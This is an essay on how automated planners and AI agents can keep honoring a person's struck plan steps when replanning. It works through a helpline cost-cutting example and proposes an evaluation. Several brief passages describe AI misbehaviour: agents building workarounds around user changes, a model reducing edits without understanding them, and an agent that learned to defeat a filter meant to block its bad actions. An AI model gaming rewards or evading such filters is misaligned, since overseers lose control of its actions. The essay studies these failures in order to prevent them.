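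Their robot scores a path by its features, such as closeness to the table, and gives each feature a weight. The person knows the right weights and the robot does not. When the person pushes, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wanted. It then updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the wanted path − features of the planned path)

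Here α sets how fast the robot learns. If α is 0.1 and the push raises the path's total for closeness from 20 to 60, the weight on closeness rises by 4. The robot immediately plans the rest of its movement with the new weights.

Ten people tested the robot on three tasks in which it started with the wrong objective. They had to make it keep a cup upright, carry the cup lower or keep it away from a laptop. The learning robot needed significantly less pushing than one that gave way and then resumed its old path, and it kept closer to the desired behaviour. Participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find the learning robot more predictable.

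Bajcsy and colleagues chose the correct objective themselves and showed it to the participants. They also told the robot which two features mattered. Outside the laboratory, a robot would have many more features to choose from and would have to work out which one the person was trying to correct.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) addresses one version of this problem. Someone who pushes the mug down may also tilt it by accident. If the total for uprightness falls from 90 to 80 in the example above, the robot reduces that weight by 1 and does less to avoid spilling coffee. In the paper's method, the robot instead assumes that each push is meant to correct only one feature, and it updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, here closeness.

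This remedy works less well when a person deletes a step, because a deletion removes all of the step's effects at once. When the manager deletes step B, the plan's saving falls from 37 thousand to 17 thousand. A planner that used the 2017 rule would then give less weight to saving money, even though the manager wants to save as much as before. Updating only the feature that changed most might not prevent this error, because that feature might well be the saving.

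A robot can learn things from several corrections that it can't learn from just one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore has the robot interpret a series of pushes together. Armstrong's cleaning robot would similarly have to compare several prohibitions to find what they had in common.

### Written preferences inferred from edits

A language model can write down its guess about why a person made an edit. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant that does this with a method called CIPHER. After a user edits a draft, the model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief", and CIPHER stores it with the document. For each new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their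 descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions.

The researchers tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 e-mails. GPT-4 played the user, with a different preference for each kind of document, such as news retold for young children or encyclopedia articles in bullet points. The researchers counted how many tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. CIPHER reduced this count by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for e-mails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

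Two other methods inferred a single preference and applied it to every document. On summaries, the user had to change more of the methods' output than they would have without any learning. A preference that is right for one kind of document can make other kinds worse, so the scope of an edit matters here too.

CIPHER often inferred users' preferences incorrectly. For summaries, its inferred preference was closest to the right one only about half the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Gao and colleagues found that the most common cause of failures on summaries was the first inference from the edit, where the model often missed, for example, that the user wanted something brief. Users can read and correct the preferences because they are in plain language.

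CIPHER uses the edits to produce a description for the model to follow. The researchers count changes only to measure the result, not to train the model to avoid edits. Later work also trains on the edits themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses ways of using them as preferences, as examples to imitate and as rewards. Using edits as rewards could bring back the problem that Cursor found, since a model can reduce editing without understanding the edits.

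*DoubleAgents* (2025) applies the idea to plans by having a language model compare the system's plan with the user's version and summarize the difference, along with the stage the work had reached. In its example, the user removes Tracy and Jack from a plan for contacting people but keeps Tanya and Adam, "who are both faculty members". The summary records the deletion, which the revised plan alone would not show. The mention of faculty also suggests a reason for the edit, but the user may have had a different one.

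*Promptile* (2026), a system that suggests reusable pieces of prompts, records less about why users reject a suggestion. If they often reject a piece in some situation, the system gives it lower priority in similar situations. Such a rule would move B down the helpline planner's list but leave B′ where it was.

### What two strikes reveal

In the helpline example, the manager may have struck B because customers must be able to phone, or because the company must merely have a line. Suppose the planner initially gives the first reason a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Suppose also that a manager with either reason would strike B with probability 0.9 and overlook it with probability 0.1.

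To update these probabilities, the planner multiplies each one by the chance of what it observed under that reason, then divides by the sum of the products. For the strike on B, the products are 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which add up to 0.9. The first probability is still 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. The strike gives no evidence about the reason because it was equally likely under both.

The planner now proposes B′, and the manager strikes that too. The probability of striking B′ is 0.9 for a manager who wants customers to be able to phone, and 0.1 for a manager who only needs a line to exist and so would have little reason to strike it.

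| | Customers must be able to phone | A line must merely exist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any strike | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the manager strikes B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability after the strike on B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the manager strikes B′ | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the strike on B′ | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This time the products are 0.63 and 0.03, which sum to 0.66, and 0.63 divided by 0.66 is about 0.95. The second strike is informative because the two reasons lead to different expectations about B′.

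After the first strike, the planner could have learned as much as it did from the second by asking whether customers need to be able to phone or the company only needs to have a line. If the manager's answer is right nine times out of ten, an answer that customers must be able to phone has the same likelihoods as a strike on B′, 0.9 and 0.1, so it also raises the probability to 0.95. With the question, the manager doesn't have to find the fault in another plan.

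Waiting for a second strike is also riskier. With probability 0.07, customers need to phone and the manager overlooks B′, so the company cuts the helpline to one hour a week. The planner does not need to ask if every likely reason leads to the same repair. If B′ were not on the list, for example, the planner would need A, C, D and E whichever reason was right.

Bajcsy and colleagues' 2017 robot never asks questions. To keep its calculations fast enough, it assumes that it will know the correct objective at the next moment, so it has no reason to look for information. They expected that giving a robot more features to consider would change this, "likely requiring active information gathering". A robot's questions would also need monitoring, because a model can learn to ask them to avoid a penalty, as Composer did.

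### Mistaken inferences and accidental edits

The calculation assumes that one of the two reasons is correct. Suppose the manager instead wants to protect the operators' jobs. Most of them would lose their jobs if the line opened for an hour a week, so the manager strikes B′ as well, and the planner assigns 95 per cent probability to a wrong reason. It then proposes A, C, D and E, which cuts the night staff. A question that offered only the two original reasons could lead to the same mistake, so the manager needs to be able to give a different answer.

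People also strike steps by accident. Suppose the manager objects to 100 of 1,000 steps and strikes 90 of them, but also strikes 1 per cent of the other 900 by mistake. That makes 9 accidental strikes out of 99, or one in eleven. If most steps are acceptable, a noticeable share of even a careful editor's strikes can be accidental. A second strike on a similar step makes an accident much less likely, because the manager would have had to slip twice.

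Real edits are messier than simulated ones. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which studies clinicians' edits to medical notes drafted by a language model, warns against assuming that every edit is a correct example to learn from. It also notes that the 2024 writing experiments used simulated edits that were not based on real users' behavior.

The absence of an edit can mislead too. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) prompts a model to infer preferences from the changes a user has "made (or not made)". If the manager leaves B′ in the plan, the calculation above lowers the probability that customers must be able to phone from 0.7 to 0.21. But if the manager reads only half of the revisions, it should fall only to 0.57. A strike on B′ would still raise it to 0.95, because the manager must have read that revision to strike it.

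A system needs some idea of when people intervene. *MILE* (2025) estimates both when a person will take over from a robot and what they will do. It assumes the person accurately understands how the robot behaves, which the paper lists as a limitation. It also considers only the current moment, although people may wait to see whether the robot will fail in a way they can still fix. *Q-OIL* (2026) uses data from real interventions and lets the chance of intervening depend on recent events.

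Finally, an edit can be deliberate but rest on a false belief, like the counter-edits in the coding tests. Suppose the manager struck B because they thought a regulator required the company to have a telephone line, but the regulator dropped that rule last year. The planner could infer the reason correctly and still keep a line that the company no longer needs. More strikes would only make it more confident. If it asked for the reason, somebody could check whether the rule was still in force.

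## What a replanner must do to preserve an edit

The seven cases so far differ in why somebody had to revise the plan and in who decided whether the revision was good.

| Case | What forced the revision | What stayed fixed | What the block covered | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical plan repair | A random disturbance | The goal, and as much of the old plan as possible | A step that no longer worked | A validity check and a count of changes |
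| Happiness thought experiment | A penalty from the programmers | The rest of the objective | One step, then wider kinds of step | The programmers, until they lost control |
| Formal planner | A user's question or ban | The goal, the model and earlier restrictions | An action, or an outcome if the model has a term for it | The user, who compared two plans |
| Plan editors for agents | A user's edit, or an agent that got stuck | Finished steps in Plover, unselected steps in AMBIPOM's targeted replans | A step in the plan's text | The user, who could reject or undo the revision |
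| Travel itineraries | A lost booking | The traveller's request | One flight, hotel or attraction | Automatic checks and a count of changes |
| Coding agents | A user's mistaken change to the code | The task and its tests | Nothing, since the user wanted the agent to keep the change | The tests |
| Learning from overrides | A supervisor who stopped or replaced an action | The reward | An action | The reward, and researchers who looked at how the agent earned it |

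The block nearly always applied to a step and not to its outcome. Blocking the step is enough when a booking is lost, since nobody objects to what the booking was for. It is often not enough when a person strikes a step from the plan, because they may object to what the step would achieve. Only the formal planner could reliably block an outcome.

In studies where a program scored the result, a close substitute that defeated the purpose of an edit could have received full marks. Users of the formal planner and the plan editors knew why they had made their edits, but the studies did not record whether an outcome they had rejected came back. The experiments with the coffee-carrying robot came closer to testing this, because the researchers measured the robot's behaviour against an objective that they had chosen and shown to the participants.

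A replanner that preserves edits needs several safeguards, because each one fails in some cases if it works alone.

### A record that outlasts the plan

A planner that replans from scratch loses any edit that exists only in the old plan. The system therefore has to store each strike outside the plan, with the name of the person who made it, and apply it in every later replan.

Krarup and colleagues' system preserves earlier edits with almost no extra work, because it adds each restriction to a planning problem that already contains the previous ones. A ban from the first round still applies in the fifth. An older paper by Drabble, Dalton and Tate, *Repairing Plans On-the-fly*, describes Optimum-AIV, a planner that the European Space Agency commissioned for assembling and testing spacecraft. The Ariane IV team used it to plan production of the rocket's equipment bays. Optimum-AIV records the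 user's choices between alternatives and draws on them when the plan later needs repair. It leaves the repair to the user, so a rejected alternative is less likely to return unnoticed.

The record must cover every way a person can intervene. Plover keeps a branching history of approved plans and labels each version with the cause of the change. But users can also take over the mouse and keyboard, and Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge that the plan does not yet incorporate those actions. If a user closes the Amazon page by hand, the replanner may have no record of it.

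Even an accurate record of "not B" still permits B′, a close variant of B. The record can also remain in force after the reason for it is gone, for instance if the regulator drops the rule that led the manager to strike B. It therefore needs to include a scope and a reason, and somebody must be able to withdraw it.

### A scope and a reason

Salerno and colleagues recommended that users of coding agents be able to refuse either one action or a whole approach. Similarly, when someone strikes a step, a plan editor could let them choose whether to rule out only that step, all steps of that kind, or the outcome, and whether the choice applies to later plans. A formal planner can then enforce a ban on an outcome in every search, if its model includes that outcome.

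People can choose a scope badly, though, because they have not seen the alternatives. A manager who picks "cuts to opening hours" rules out B′ but not the plan that leaves one operator to take every call. Giving a reason is easier, because the manager already knows why they made the edit.

Few people volunteer a reason for their edits. In the AMBIPOM user study, He and colleagues sorted participants' 178 messages to the model into instructions and descriptions of a problem, and all but 9 were instructions. A replanner will therefore usually have to infer the reason or ask for it.

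It should then show the person what it has inferred. Plover's panel of inferred constraints does part of this, but people can easily approve a general sentence such as "customers must be able to phone" without thinking through its consequences. A better message would add that the planner will now exclude B′ and the single-operator plan but still consider fewer night staff. If the manager struck B to protect jobs, the last item would show that the planner had inferred the wrong reason.

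The planner then has to check new steps against the reason for the edit, because recording the reason beside the plan does not alone affect which steps it chooses.

### What the struck step was for

To compare a new step with the deleted one, a planner needs a record of why the deleted step was in the plan. Researchers call this information plan rationale. *Rationale in planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) divides it into causes, dependencies and decisions.

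A causal record links a step that makes a fact true to a later step that needs it. In one example, step 4 puts up scaffolding and step 6 needs it. The planner can also use the record to determine how long the scaffolding has to stay up.

Dependencies link steps to the choices that produced them. Polyak and Tate illustrate this with a planner that Hayes described in 1975. A robot sets out to push two boxes together and discovers that a door is locked. The planner traces the blocked move to the decision to use that door, discards that decision and everything that depended on it, and searches for another route. It keeps the rest of the plan.

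O-Plan, a planner developed at the University of Edinburgh, used two tables to repair plans while people or machines were carrying them out. One lists the effects of every step. The other, the goal structure table, lists each condition that a step needs and the steps that supply it. As Drabble and colleagues explain, O-Plan responds to a missing effect as follows:

1. It checks whether any later step needed the effect. If none did, it ignores the failure.
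2. If a step did need it, O-Plan looks for another step already in the plan that supplies the same effect.
3. If there is none, it adds new steps that supply it.

In the O-Plan demonstration, a truck's engine failed during the evacuation of a fictional island. If there was time, a repair crew towed the truck to the airport with the passengers still aboard. Otherwise, a helicopter or another truck collected them. All these repairs restore what the plan lost when the truck broke down, and no one had objected to using the truck.

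If the manager strikes B, O-Plan would follow the same procedure and find in the goal structure table that B supplied a saving of 20 thousand. It would then search for another step that supplies a similar saving and find the near substitute, B′. The table records what the plan needed from B, but the manager may have objected to something else that B did.

The table of effects is more useful here. Suppose the helpline planner's table were complete enough to include these entries.

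| Effect | B | B′ | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company has no telephone line | Yes | No | No |
| Customers can hardly ever get through | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most telephone operators lose their jobs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some night staff lose their jobs | No | No | Yes |

The saving is B's purpose. The next three effects are side effects, which no goal or other step requires, and any of them could be the reason for the strike. B′ shares two of the three, so the planner should treat it as a possible near substitute. The table also shows why it is useful to ask which effect the manager objected to. B′ is fine if the manager objected only to having no line, but not if the manager objected to either of the other two effects.

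This comparison catches B′ even though its name and opening hours differ from B's. But it assumes that people accept the purpose and dislike a side effect. In the happiness example, the programmers object to the kind of happiness that heroin produces, so a comparison that ignored the purpose would miss their objection. The comparison also produces many false alarms if every shared side effect counts against a step, since two harmless cuts might both require somebody to fill in the same form.

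Polyak and Tate found that planning researchers had paid the least attention to decisions, which are records of the alternatives considered and the reasons for choosing between them. If the planner had shown the manager that B beat B′ by only 1 thousand, the manager might have dealt with both at once. People who plan together routinely exchange this sort of information. In a 1993 experiment that Polyak and Tate describe, pairs of people made plans over a microphone, and none simply listed actions. They discussed goals, relevant facts and problems with each other's proposals, which is much more information than a planner gets from a strike with no explanation.

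### Comparing the results of plans

Plan distance compares lists of actions. Another approach is to compare the state of the world before and after a plan, assuming that people want to keep whatever the goal does not require changing.

Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, define the disruption of a plan π as

D(π) = |I △ Γ(I, π)|

where I is the set of facts that are true at the start, Γ(I, π) is the set that are true after the plan, and △ picks out the facts that are in one set but not the other. In their example, a truck has to take a green package from C to A and a blue one from B to C. The truck starts at C. Two plans deliver both packages in the same number of actions, but one leaves the truck at A and the other brings it back to C. Each object that ends up somewhere new counts twice, once for the location it has left and once for the location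 it has gained. The disruption is 6 for the first plan and 4 for the second, which is better if C is the depot.

This work extends a 2022 method by Klassen and colleagues for planning without unnecessary side effects. That method only minimized the changes, whereas Pozanco and colleagues weigh them against the cost of the plan. They tested two ways of doing so on 1,847 standard problems. The exact method checks every fact once the goal is reached, and it solved at most 138 problems, compared with 948 for an ordinary planner that ignored disruption. The approximate method penalizes each action that moves facts away from their starting values, and it solved up to 893. It can overcount, because it penalizes a change even if a later action reverses it.

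On most problems, the lowest-cost plan was among the least disruptive. There were exceptions, such as a satellite problem where the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed 8 facts, while another had a cost of 12 and changed only 3.

For human edits, the advantage of measuring disruption is that it compares a new plan's final state with the world as it is now, when customers can still phone. Patrón and Birch's measure compares the new plan's final state with the draft's.

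Even so, the simple count can select B′. Suppose the model has one fact for each of A, C, D and E, and one for whether customers can get through by telephone. The plan with B′ changes three facts and the plan with D and E changes four. If the manager gives telephone access a weight of 3 and the other facts a weight of 1, the plan with B′ totals 5 and the plan with D and E totals 4, so the replanner selects D and E. Pozanco and colleagues treat all facts alike and leave such weights to future work. Choosing the weights would again require knowing the manager's reason.

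### Giving up enough

Logicians studied a related problem in the theory of belief change. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions for "contraction", in which someone stops accepting a claim without accepting its opposite. If the claim still follows from the person's other beliefs, they also have to give up enough of those beliefs that it no longer follows, while keeping as many as possible.

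For example, someone might believe that Ann has a key to the archive and that anyone with a key can get in. It follows that Ann can get in. To stop believing that she can, the person must give up one of the first two beliefs but can keep the other. Logic alone does not determine which to keep, so the theory adds a way to choose.

Suppose the manager wants the claim "the planner might cut customers off" to stop being true. The claim follows from the availability of either B or B′, so both must be removed. Removing B alone would leave the claim true, just as crossing out "Ann can get in" would. A, C, D and E can stay because none of them supports the claim.

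The parallel suggests that after a strike, a replanner should first give up enough of the plan to honor the strike, and then keep as much of the rest as possible. A rule that only minimizes changes puts the second aim ahead of the first.

Contraction does not solve the problem of scope, because somebody still has to name the claim to give up. It also only removes claims, so its nearest equivalent in the helpline example is the plan with A and C alone. When the planner then adds steps to make up the saving, it has to check that they do not bring back the rejected outcome.

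### Approval for what is new

A planner can ask the manager to approve every step that was not in the draft, and show each one beside the step it replaces. In a list of four steps, "Open the helpline one hour a week" looks like a small saving. With the label "replaces: close the telephone helpline, which you struck", the manager can more easily see that the new step comes close to the closure they rejected.

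Existing tools supply parts of this. Plover displays the current and proposed plans side by side with a summary of the differences. Magentic-UI, by Mozannar and colleagues, requests approval for actions that are irreversible or harmful. Reducing the helpline's hours is easy to reverse, so this kind of check might let B′ through. After a person strikes a step, the replanner should also request approval for any new step that resembles it.

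Approval protects an edit only while people pay attention, and some participants in the earlier studies became less careful over time. Asking people to approve only the added steps gives them less to review.

### Permission to miss the goal

If the planner must reach 30 thousand, each strike makes the remaining near substitutes more valuable. It must be allowed to return a plan that falls short and report the size of the shortfall. The audits of coding agents support this, since the instruction that reliably prevented workarounds in one of them was to stop and report.

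A replanner should report whether the goal is out of reach or the search ran out of time. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* counts timeouts and errors as failures, because failing to find a repair doesn't prove that none exists. Similarly, a language model that has tried three ideas hasn't shown that no other would work. With the helpline steps excluded, however, the planner can check all 16 combinations of A, C, D and E and establish that only the full set reaches 30.

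A good report also lists changes that would make the goal reachable. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (Swanbeck and Pryor, 2026) describes a system that can diagnose why no arrangement of a robot's hardware, software and behaviour will do a task, and find the smallest change that would make the task possible again. In the paper's search-and-rescue demonstration, the robot then adopts a new arrangement itself. That is sensible when a sensor breaks, but after a strike, the smallest change that makes the goal reachable may be to ignore the strike. The system should therefore offer the options and let the person choose.

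Allowing a planner to fall short of its goal makes it easy for the planner to stop too soon. A planner that always returned A and C would never restore a rejected outcome, but it would leave the manager to find D and E.

### An objective that accepts the loss

The plan loses 20 thousand when B is struck, and the planner's rule ranks highest a step that recovers nearly all of it. The other safeguards then have to keep out steps that the planner's objective still favours.

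Lowering the target by the amount B contributed, from 30 to 10, makes the problem worse. B′ alone saves 19, so the rule of fewest steps now selects a plan with only B′, and the company loses A and C as well.

A better approach is to give no credit for savings that depend on the rejected effect. If customers must be able to phone, the 19 thousand from B′ counts as zero, so the plan with B′ is credited with only 17 thousand and the planner has no reason to include B′. If the manager objected only to having no line, the saving from B′ does not depend on the rejected effect and counts in full.

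If a system learns from its results, its reward needs the same care. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter meant to block its bad actions. A comparison of effects, or a busy manager's approval, could fail in the same way if training rewards plans for getting past it.

An algorithm that ignores overrides would avoid this problem, but that is not enough to preserve an edit. The original helpline planner still chose B′ even though it had no incentive to evade the manager.

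### The helpline plan with every safeguard

The planner records that the manager struck B and compares the other options with B. B′ shares some of B's side effects, so the planner asks whether the manager wants customers to be able to phone, only wants the company to have a phone line, or had another reason for striking B.

| | Customers must be able to phone | A line must merely exist |
|---|---|---|
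| Outcome that the planner excludes | Customers can hardly ever get through | The company has no line |
| Treatment of B′ | Excluded | Allowed |
| Proposed plan | A, C, D and E | A, C and B′ |
| Saving (thousand a month) | 31 | 36 |
| New steps for the manager to approve | D and E | B′ |

In the first case, the manager may accept fewer night staff but refuse to move office. A, C and D save 24, so the planner reports a shortfall of 6. It can add that the manager could lower the target, reconsider the office, or allow B′ after all. Allowing B′ would close the gap most easily, which is why the planner should leave that choice to the manager.

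In the second case, the approval request still matters because it shows the manager that customers could phone for only one hour a week. A manager who had thought only about the regulator might realize that this is unacceptable, and the planner would then exclude B′ and propose D and E.

If the manager doesn't answer, the planner can propose A, C, D and E as the safer plan, since it satisfies both of the likely reasons for striking B. The planner should not carry out that plan, though, because the manager might have struck B to protect jobs, in which case D would be unwelcome. Until someone answers, the company can go ahead with A and C, which the manager has already read and left in the plan.

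The record matters again a month later if the company finds it cannot publish the help pages. Without C, the plan in the first case saves only 22. A planner with no record that B was struck could restore it and save 42, well above the target, whereas a planner with the record would report a shortfall of 8. In the second case, A and B′ save 27, and adding either D or E brings the total to 34.

### What the safeguards cost

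Each question and approval takes time. Venkatesan and colleagues report that when their first author supervised the test of Plover, typed corrections took less than 15 seconds each and edits to the plan less than 20. If giving a reason for a strike takes about as long as typing a correction, giving reasons for ten strikes would add less than two and a half minutes. An ordinary user would probably be slower, and interruptions have drawbacks beyond the time they take.

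Reading a strike too broadly can do more harm. If the planner excludes B′ when the manager cared only about the regulator, the company gives up 5 thousand a month and makes two unnecessary cuts. If the planner takes the strike to forbid all cuts to support staff, it also excludes D. A, C and E then save only 24, and the planner tells the manager that the target is out of reach when a good plan exists. Broad bans also accumulate, so a planner that carries them all into later months may eventually have few useful options left.

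The hardest harm to control comes from effects that nobody put in the model. Suppose the office move in E disconnects the telephones for two weeks. A planner with no record of this would recommend E as a way to keep customers in touch. Adding the disconnection to the model might not be enough, because the telephones work again by the end, and a measure that compares only the first and last states would not count the outage. The planner would need a constraint on every state in between. Showing the manager each new step gives them a chance to notice what the model omits, but they may not know about the telephones either.

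### A test that counts both kinds of error

A fair test must penalize a planner both for bringing back what someone rejected and for refusing a repair the person would have welcomed. Otherwise a planner could score perfectly by always accepting near substitutes or by never accepting them.

The test could use pairs of cases with the same draft, strike and available steps but different hidden reasons for the strike. In one case, the near substitute repeats the outcome the person objected to, while in the other it is the best repair. The helpline example is such a pair.

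| What the system does | The substitute is unacceptable | The substitute is the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the substitute | The rejected outcome returns | Correct |
| Adopts a different valid repair | Correct | An acceptable repair is blocked |
| Reports that it cannot reach the goal | A false shortfall, if another repair exists | A false shortfall, and an acceptable repair is blocked |

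The return rate would be the share of cases in the middle column where the rejected outcome comes back, by any step. The block rate would be the share of cases in the last column where the system blocks the acceptable repair. A planner that always used the substitute would have a return rate of 100 per cent and a block rate of zero, and one that never used it would have the reverse. If a planner asked for the reason, got the right answer nine times out of ten and always acted on the answer it got, both rates would be about 10 per cent. Researchers should report the two rates separately because the relative harm of the errors depends on the task. For example, cutting off emergency calls is much worse than overpaying for an office.

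Evaluations should also report how many questions and approvals the system requested. A system that asked about every step could bring both rates close to zero and be too tiresome to use. Some runs should provide the reason for the edit at the start, others only if the system asks, and others not at all. When nobody answers, the system should pass if it waits or carries out only the steps the person has already accepted.

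Before using a case, the researchers would have to check that it works, much as Tan and colleagues checked their conflicting code edits against the tests. The draft must reach the goal, but must fail to reach it without the struck step. The substitute must reach the goal in both members of the pair but violate the hidden reason in only one. Some additional cases should have no acceptable repair, so that the right answer is to report the shortfall honestly. Others should include strikes based on a false belief. In those cases, the system should pass if it points out the mistake and lets the person decide, a response that could not earn credit under the tests in SWE-Touch.

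Each case should continue after the first repair. The researchers could remove an unrelated step, as with the help pages, and force two or three more replans to see whether the step the human struck, or a substitute for it, comes back. They would also need a simulated world with more facts than the system's model contains, and would judge each plan by what happens in that world. Otherwise, a plan that has a contractor drive past the school would pass the test, just as it passed the dispatcher's planner.
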